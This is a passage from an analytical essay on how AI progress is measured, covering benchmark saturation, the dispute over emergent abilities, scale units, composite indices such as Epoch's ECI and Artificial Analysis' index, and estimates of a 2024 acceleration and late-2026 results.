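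The results of another experiment are even further from the formula. *h1* (2025) reports that a model solved 82.8% of single primary-school mathematics problems but only 35.1% of chains of two and 20.1% of chains of three. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% and 56.7% of the chains, respectively. Long tasks evidently need something that short ones don't test, and the paper argues that developers have to train for it specifically. If so, a model could improve greatly at long tasks while its scores on short ones barely change.

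### New tests reset the curve

Suppose that capability rises by one unit a year and that a report card begins with a test of difficulty 3. By the formula above, the best model scores 4.7% at the start, 50% after three years and 95.3% after six. The editors then replace the saturated test with one of difficulty 9, and the model that scored 95.3% on the old test scores 4.7% on the new one. Scores follow the same curve over the next six years, so the chart shows a slow start, a fast middle and a plateau twice, even though capability rose at a constant rate.

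If the editors had chosen a test with a difficulty of 12, the best model would have started at 0.2% and taken three years to reach 4.7%. Readers would have seen a long stagnation and then a burst, both due to the choice of test.

How fast scores rise also depends on how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues' full formula multiplies *C* − *D* by a slope, which is steeper when the questions are all about equally hard. With a slope of 3, the climb from 4.7% to 95.3% takes two years instead of six. So the 30 points that models gained in a year on Humanity's Last Exam don't show whether they were improving faster or slower than when they were gaining on MMLU.

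Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, looked at how often real benchmarks follow these shapes. They collected 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, though only about half had results from three or more dates. For 1,079 curves with enough data, they used an algorithm to group the record scores by shape:

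| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

More than a fifth of the curves looked more like a burst than a steady climb. The algorithm put every curve in the nearest group, however loosely it fitted, so this isn't a count of sharp jumps. But it makes "gradual" a doubtful description of progress on individual tests, at least up to 2022.

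The plateaus are also hard to interpret, because a curve looks the same whether scores have reached the ceiling, the technology has stalled or researchers have lost interest, as Ott and colleagues note. They also show how related benchmarks follow one another. Scores on CIFAR-10, in which a program sorts pictures into ten classes, saturated before those on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. VQA 2 is a later version of VQA 1, a test of questions about pictures. On language tasks, they saw a slight cluster of large gains around 2018 and 2019, and suggest that abilities may have surged while the tests still had room to show it. An average would not hide a surge like that, shared by many tests.

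In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

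Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap, and count a benchmark as highly saturated if the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Five models all stuck at 30% would count as saturated, although the researchers call that stagnation and say that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. They also replace the number of questions with its square root, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. They therefore treat a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100, so at scores around 90%, a gap of 2.5 points would count as high saturation. If the calculation used all 10,000 questions, the same gap would be more than five standard errors.

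When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the ranking of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), so the ranking is reliable. But only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, which makes the figure of 29 out of 60 much less reliable.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A dispute about language models that began in 2022 centred on the effect of strict scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, and the trend among the smaller ones would not have predicted it. The paper plotted scores against the computation used to train each model. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose sharply. On MMLU,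 models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Wei and colleagues themselves noted that scoring may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence" if a long answer has to match the correct one exactly. They found that on six of the tasks, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the scores were still close to random. But they thought exact-match scoring was an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tasks.

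At the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the objection into a general theory. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and the answer has *L* tokens, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*, while the expected number of wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

As *p* rises, the accuracy curve bends sharply upwards if *L* is large, as in the fifty-step task, but the number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's answers to two kinds of arithmetic problem by "token edit distance", the number of tokens one would have to change to get the right answer. The jumps became smooth curves, although the answers were the same. Testing on more questions also showed that small models that had appeared to score zero were right slightly more often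 than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model rated the correct option most likely. For Google's LaMDA family of models, they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct option, and the jumps disappeared.

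Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately. They built networks that compress and reconstruct images, whose error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all of them, and they say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

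Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict rule is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues show how arbitrary partial credit can be with the sum of 4,237 and 5,487, which is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 may be only one token away, but it is off by 7,000.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump gets gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost 100%. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they require a series of steps, and one error can spoil the rest.

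So the two sides disagree less about the data than about which curve matters. A smooth underlying curve helps the gradualist's case if people can use it to forecast when the strict score will rise. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The loss on small models improved steadily, but people couldn't tell from it at what size the arithmetic would start to work. Some jumps also remained after the metric was changed. On a task that involved transcribing the phonetic alphabet, even the loss had a sharp kink.

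All of these curves are plotted against model size or computation, not dates. If developers released models of every size in turn, an ability could emerge abruptly with size and still arrive gradually over the years. In practice, the jumps in size between models are large. Google's PaLM, for instance, came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each about eight times the size of the one before.

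### What researchers have found since 2025

Later work by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggests that both sides were partly right. They trained small models from hundreds of random starting points at each size, where earlier researchers had usually trained one. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that could do it and those that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained a single model at each size could therefore easily see a jump.

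The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss, so strict scoring can't be the whole explanation. They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters after resetting its last layer 80 times and retraining it partly on MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the training data, some versions learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored near zero. These experiments used very small models because nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. If the pattern holds for large models, a developer who trains one has a real chance of being surprised by the result, even when the average over many attempts would have been predictable.

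*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports breaks that a pass mark can't explain, because they occurred at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

Evidence on the other side comes from a study by Sun and Wang, described by Berti and colleagues. It analysed public results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This sample is much broader than the few famous model families in the original dispute, but the result is an average over thousands of models. If different families improved suddenly at different sizes, the combined curve would be smooth for the same reason as the average of twenty tests. Sun and Wang allowed for differences in architecture, but that may not be enough to remove the effect.

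Berti and colleagues also think that Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold for emergence too high. The threshold was a score of 100, where the score is the total improvement divided by the typical step between one model and the next. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

### Ordinal and interval scales

Statisticians distinguish between ordinal scales, on which only the order of the values has meaning, and interval scales, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner-up may finish a second or an hour behind the winner. Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30.

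Progress is steady if the gains in equal periods are equal, and accelerating if they are growing. Both descriptions compare the sizes of gains, so both need an interval scale. To show what happens without one, the table converts a score that rises by 20 points a year in two ways that keep the models in the same order.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gain each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
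| Original score | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Score squared, divided by 100 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 12, 20, 28 |
| Square root of score, times 10 | 44.7 | 63.2 | 77.5 | 89.4 | 18.5, 14.2, 12.0 |

Progress is steady in the top row, speeds up in the middle row and slows down in the bottom row. If the score only ranks the models, there is no reason to prefer any of these rows, and the two statements have no fixed meaning.

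The percentage of correct answers on a test is an interval scale for the number of correct answers, but not necessarily for ability, since the last ten questions may be far harder than the first ten. The gradualist's premise that measured progress has been gradual is therefore incomplete without a unit. The same is true of the AI Index's headline that capability "is accelerating", which is based on percentages of a human baseline.

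Some statements about progress depend only on the order of models' scores, such as whether this year's best model beats last year's, or how many months one company takes to match another. That delay in months is the same on every row of the table. Measuring a discontinuity in years of ordinary progress helps for a similar reason, but it doesn't remove the problem. Estimating ordinary progress requires extending the earlier trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

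### Does general capability have a vertical axis?

Some people go further and argue that no existing measure puts general AI capability on an interval scale. A score would have to be proportional to the skill it tests, and that skill would have to be proportional to general capability. The second condition can fail even when the measurement is perfect. For example, we can count exactly how many words a translator translates in an hour, but doubling that speed doesn't make the translator twice as good.

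General capability is also a mixture of skills, such as programming, writing and vision, and there is no agreed way to weight them. Giving more weight to coding and less to reading clocks would make recent progress look faster. The tests also change, because their designers aim them at tasks that current models do badly. The S-curve doesn't supply a natural unit either, because its equal intervals depend on the shape that Ho and colleagues assumed. A different curve that fitted the scores about as well would stretch some intervals and shrink others.

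An obvious solution is to measure progress in units that people already use, such as working time, because an hour is the same length anywhere on the scale. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers often pay for labour by time, so the length of the tasks a model can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on short questions. The time horizon is based on this idea. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

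Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with time horizons and found a fairly close fit (an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). Each unit of capability multiplied the time horizon by about 40. Starting from one-minute tasks, one unit of progress would bring a model to 40-minute tasks, and two units would bring it to tasks of about 27 hours. These two steps are equal on the capability scale, but the second is about 40 times as large when measured in hours.

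Measuring tasks in hours has the advantage that researchers can check the figures by timing people. But the result depends on whom they time, since an expert may finish in an hour what takes a novice a week. A scale in hours also implies that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is a smaller advance than going from 20-hour to 40-hour tasks, and it is unclear whether that is true. A longer task may be harder, or it may just contain more of the same work.

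Measuring progress in money avoids some of these difficulties. If customers will pay twice as much for one model as for another, it is worth twice as much to them, however the two models' abilities compare. Money may well be the best unit available for someone who cares about economic effects. It is less reliable as a measure of technical progress, because prices and revenue also depend on competition, costs and how many people have found a use for the product, so they can jump or stall without any change in the models.

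## How many tests are combined into one capability number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so a good score counts for more on a harder benchmark. A plain average wouldn't work because models are tested on different benchmarks. An old model that scored 80% on easy questions would rank above a new one that scored 40% on very hard ones.

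### The formula and the fit

The method comes from Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. It resembles item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The formula is the S-curve again, this time with a separate slope for each benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

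Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public scale. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 25% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 39% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. A model with an ECI of 150 should get 72% and 59%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML.

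Ho and colleagues based the original fit on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. They dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest came from outside sources, whose set-ups vary.

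The fit uses least squares. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared errors. If the formula predicts 60% and the model got 70%, that score adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds and estimates 253 numbers, with about five scores for each. It doesn't use release dates or training computation, so a rise in estimated capabilities over time would be a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

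The public index keeps the same curve, but Epoch AI now fits it with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. The method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

### Comparing models that share no test

The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models connect them. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1:

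| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| New | not taken | 73.1% |

By the formula, Middle's capability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is 3 units harder than the easy one. Old is level with the easy test and New is 1 unit above the hard one, so New is 3 + 1 = 4 units more capable than Old. For the empty cells, the formula predicts that Old would get 4.7% on the hard test and New 98.2% on the easy one.

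In the real data, many models link the tests as Middle does here, and the fit finds the best compromise between them. But the distance between old and new models still depends on the scores that connect them. If Middle had seen some of the easy questions in training and scored 95.3% instead of 88.1%, it would seem to be 3 units above the easy test, the hard test would seem 4 units harder than the easy one, and New would come out 5 units above Old. The models would keep their order, but the measured progress between Old and New would grow by a quarter, although neither model's scores had changed.

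Something similar happens with real benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a comparable scale to 4,605 scores to measure how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for improving quality. Ten benchmarks linked the older models to the newer ones. Six of them behaved differently for models released at different times, which can be a sign of contamination. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998). Yet under two of three ways of handling measurement error, it roughly halved the part of the price fall that came from rising capability. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been chance. A scale can therefore rank models almost perfectly and still be well off about the pace of progress, which the gradualist argument depends on.

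The links are weakest near the ends of the S-curve, where a few lucky answers can look like a large gain in capability, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet.

### Where zero is, and how large a point is

The formula depends on capability and difficulty only through their difference. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling all of them and halving every slope. The data can't determine the zero point or the unit, so somebody has to choose them.

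Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no margin of error because they define the scale. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to research tasks in computer science, using a scale with the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and ten points for each unit of log-odds.

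Epoch AI calls absolute ECI scores meaningless by themselves, so GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. But Epoch AI holds that equal differences should in theory be equally impressive, so a rise from 100 to 110 is as large a step as one from 140 to 150. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between the two anchor models would be four doublings, or a 16-fold increase.

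This equality depends on the S-curve, but Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well (an *R*² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). A rise from 88% to 98% is the same size as one from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but nearly five times as large on the S-curve. The choice of curve matters less with many overlapping tests than it would with a single test.

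### How well the index predicts other results

Ho and colleagues report that the formula reproduces the scores that went into it with an average *R*² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. In a hundred trials that each dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated yearly progress usually stayed within about a fifth of its original value.

A better check uses results from outside the index. The tasks that researchers use to measure time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models with a known time horizon, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested it on the rest. The *R*² was 0.85. Individual benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten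 models, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average.

The correlation of 0.85 is good evidence that the index captures something beyond its own tests. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because newer models do better on both measures, and any two quantities that rise over the same years will be correlated. A close match among models released within the same few months would be more convincing.

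Many users found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but when the index is fitted with older models included, the later step is larger, at about 1.0 unit compared with about 0.6. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later step feel smaller, and warn that the estimates for early models rest on little data. Either explanation could be right, so the comparison is weak evidence.

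They also looked for signs that companies train for particular tests or report only flattering results. They compared recent benchmarks on which at least one leading company had published a score with recent benchmarks on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the first group, about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large. However, with nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models train for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

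### Is one number enough?

The formula assumes that a single number describes everything a model can do. If that were true, the formula's errors would look random, but some of them correlate with which company made the model. Ho and colleagues found that the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

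In an earlier analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham searched nearly the same data for the few patterns that account for most of the differences between models. The first was general capability, and the second, which he named "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a common profile among Claude models. The weakness in mathematics may be fading. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), recent Claude models still do better on software than their general ECI would suggest, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 score within a point of it on mathematics.

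The most direct test of the assumption is *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which examines whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that other tests don't. It covers 421 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks, four of which test paid professional work. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve. Zhu set the hypotheses and the pass marks before the analysis.

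The first test used factor analysis, which looks for hidden factors that would explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Zhu then compared the strength of each factor with a threshold based on what random numbers would produce. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79. The second, at 0.91, fell short of its threshold of 1.57. By this rule there is one general factor, and the economic benchmarks don't form a factor of their own.

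In the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or the three factors. On the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically clear, and on average it was slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average, but those methods were less accurate on the economic benchmarks to begin with.

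The two results are compatible, because a second dimension can be too weak to pass a strict threshold with 96 configurations and still improve predictions a little. On this evidence, one number is a good summary of how today's models differ, though it omits some real but modest differences.

The general factor dominates partly because newer models have tended to be better at nearly everything. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the factor, and after Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, and its interval includes no fall at all. The broad improvement reflects how developers have improved models so far, and one skill could still pull ahead of the others if they find a way to improve it separately.

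Results for individual questions also favour more than one dimension. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4,000 models on six benchmarks and predicted whether held-back answers were correct. It measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance was 0.90 with one general factor and 0.95 with an extra factor for each benchmark. Six unrelated factors with no general one also reached 0.95, but explained the links between benchmarks less well. Many of these models are variants of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

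The single number is hardest to defend when people take the tests too. Most people do almost perfectly on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking of the tests by difficulty can fit both. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single number with four, which measure fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. The best models score above every group of people on scientific knowledge but below human experts on fluid intelligence.

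This version predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does. But only 6% of its grid contains data. Repeated runs also gave different answers until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. Four numbers probably describe capability more accurately than one, but there isn't yet enough data to estimate them reliably.

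### Why splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

The least-squares fit gives each benchmark score the same weight, regardless of how many questions the benchmark has. MMLU, with roughly 16,000 questions, produces one score per model, just as a benchmark with 100 questions does. If Epoch AI split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, every model would have two nearly identical scores instead of one, and the fit's errors on that benchmark would count twice in the sum of squares.

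Suppose a model's result on one benchmark suggests a capability of 1 and its result on another suggests 3. A simple average would be 2. If the second benchmark were split in half and counted as two benchmarks, the average would become (1 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.33, even though the model answered the same questions. The actual fit uses an S-curve, so the calculation is more complicated, but the estimate shifts in the same direction.

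When several teams publish similar tests, the effect is the same as splitting one benchmark into several, which Epoch AI is unlikely to do deliberately. Five benchmarks of competition mathematics will pull the index towards mathematics, whether or not the subject deserves that much weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Working with individual questions would help, but only total scores are available for many benchmarks.

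### An index built like a stock market index

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, took a different approach to the saturation of tests. Their Aggregate State of the Art index covers 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset, such as English–German translation on a particular collection of texts. It combines the records on these pairs much as the Dow Jones or the S&P 500 combines share prices, and gives more weight to pairs on which more researchers have submitted results.

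The index rises when somebody sets a better record on an existing pair or introduces a new one. Each benchmark has a maximum score, but the index can grow without limit because people keep adding new benchmarks. It doubles about every 2.5 to 3 years, which is 26% to 32% a year. Over a much longer period, the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years.

A doubling of this index doesn't mean AI has become twice as capable. The index would rise faster if researchers published new benchmarks faster, even if models kept improving at the same rate. Counting new tasks can be justified, because old tests can't show that AI has begun to generate video or write software. But the index then measures a mixture of ability and research activity, so a smooth line could come from either.

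### An average with chosen weights

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that is much easier to calculate. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25% of the score. The company runs the tests itself.

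The weights reflect a judgement about what matters, so different purposes call for different weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes further indexes for single professions. The one for finance and accounting gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. An advantage of such weights is that readers can see them and object, whereas a statistical fit determines each benchmark's influence on the ECI.

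An average can hide large differences between category scores. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but be useful for quite different things.

The company also has to replace tests as models master them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 dropped three widely used tests for this reason, and that GPT-5.2 led with a score of 51. By August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, Claude Opus 5 led with 63. Even that minor update raised scores slightly by improving the grading. The 12-point gap therefore reflects both better models and changes to the measure, so a chart that joined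 scores from different versions would not be a record of progress. The ECI does not have this problem because its fit places each new test on the same scale as the old ones.

### If one decisive skill suddenly improved

Suppose AI systems suddenly became far better at one skill with large consequences, such as designing AI experiments, but did not yet improve at anything else.

The Artificial Analysis total would show a leap in one skill only if one of its nine tests measured that skill. If the coding score rose from 40 to 80, the total would rise by 10 points, the same as if all four categories had gained 10. Readers would have to look at the category scores to tell which had happened.

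The change would barely affect the Aggregate State of the Art index. If 50 of the 8,858 pairs measured the skill and began to improve ten times as fast, and all pairs counted equally, the index's growth rate would rise by only about 5%, for example from 28% to 29.4% a year. The index would respond strongly only later, if the new skill led to better results on many other tasks or prompted researchers to create many new ones.

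The ECI would also show very little of a leap on one benchmark. Suppose a model scores 50% on ten benchmarks of equal difficulty, all with a slope of 1. Its successor is 4 units more capable on one of them, where it scores 98.2%, and unchanged on the other nine. With the difficulties and slopes held fixed, the least-squares fit gives the successor the capability that matches its average score of 54.8%, a gain of only 0.19 units. A leap of 8 units would have raised the index by 0.20, because the score on that benchmark can't go above 100%. Refitting the benchmarks could hide even more of the change if many models made the same leap, because the fit might attribute part of it to an easier or steeper test.

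Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also notes that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for that subject.

Epoch AI also has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. These keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit but re-estimate each model's capability from its scores in that subject alone. A leap in software skill would be much easier to see there because results in other subjects couldn't dilute it. But Epoch AI scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. This hides whether a subject has been improving faster than the rest for years, though a one-off jump would still be visible.

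## What the indices show about the pace of progress

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen unevenly. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, it rose by only 0.3 points in the year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, then by almost 13 points between June and December 2024. Short periods can mislead, because most scores have a margin of error of several points and companies release their best models at irregular intervals. A lasting change in the rate would matter more to the gradualist argument than one slow year or one fast half-year.

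### A break in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a lasting change in pace by fitting two straight lines, joined at a break, to the scores of record-setting models. They estimated the date of the break along with the slopes. The estimated break was in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it, 1.95 times as fast.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the public scale, using 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The break fell on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. This is nearly the same result in different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which anchor the public scale, are 20 points apart on it and 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 points. The slopes that Ho and colleagues found convert to 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. The two analyses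 share most of their data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can bend to follow the data. Epoch AI compared the two using standard criteria that penalise this extra flexibility. One criterion favoured the broken line by 13.5 to 1, and the other, which is stricter, by 5.7 to 1. This is fairly good evidence that the pace changed, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, so the pace may have picked up gradually instead of at a particular moment.

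### Why Epoch's later figures are different

In September 2026 Epoch AI published another comparison, between reasoning models and other models. A reasoning model works through a problem at length in text before it answers. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Since then the frontier of reasoning models has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

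| Analysis | Slower rate per year | Faster rate per year | Jump between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units (about 8.4 points) | 0.689 units (about 16.4 points) | not allowed |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | not allowed |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 points | 14 points | 4.7 points |

The slower rate fell from 8 to 6 mainly because the newer analysis starts with GPT-4 and leaves out everything before 2023. In the older data, the record climbed from 109 in December 2021 to almost 126 in March 2023, a rate of more than 13 points a year. On those figures, progress in 2022 was nearly as fast as in 2025, and the speed-up of 2024 was partly a recovery from a lull after GPT-4. A gradualist could reasonably cite this as evidence of steadier progress, but the scores of the early models are very uncertain (GPT-3.5's 90% interval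 is 18 points wide), and Epoch AI advises caution with anything from before 2023.

The faster rate is a little lower in the newer analysis because the two lines no longer have to meet. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. With this 4.7-point jump allowed, a less steep line fits the later scores.

The jump also helps explain why the older analysis's interval for the break ends more than three weeks before the first reasoning models came out. Extended backwards, the two newer lines cross in February 2024. A fit that requires the lines to join has to start the faster one around then to reach the right level by the end of the year. The dating of one score probably contributed as well. The older data set has Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, while the newer one separates a May version at 127.2 from a September version at 132.7.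 Dating a record score four months early would tend to make the estimated break earlier.

### November 2026

According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend line in Epoch AI's September analysis predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. At 14 points a year, the line would have reached 174 in April 2027, about five months later. If that trend still held, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of a score that high.

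OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, so the result is less likely to be a fluke in one model's scores. Still, two releases in the same month can't establish a new rate of progress. Epoch AI also re-estimates every model's score as new results come in, so comparisons between scores from different months can be off by a point or so. OpenAI's o3-pro had 148.8 points in the December 2025 data and 147.5 in the September 2026 data.

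METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reached a similar conclusion about one company a few days earlier. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. If the estimate is right, it would be a second acceleration after the one in 2024, because the comparison period already consists largely of the faster years.

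### Four measures and eight curves

A change in one index could come from its construction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine learning tasks.

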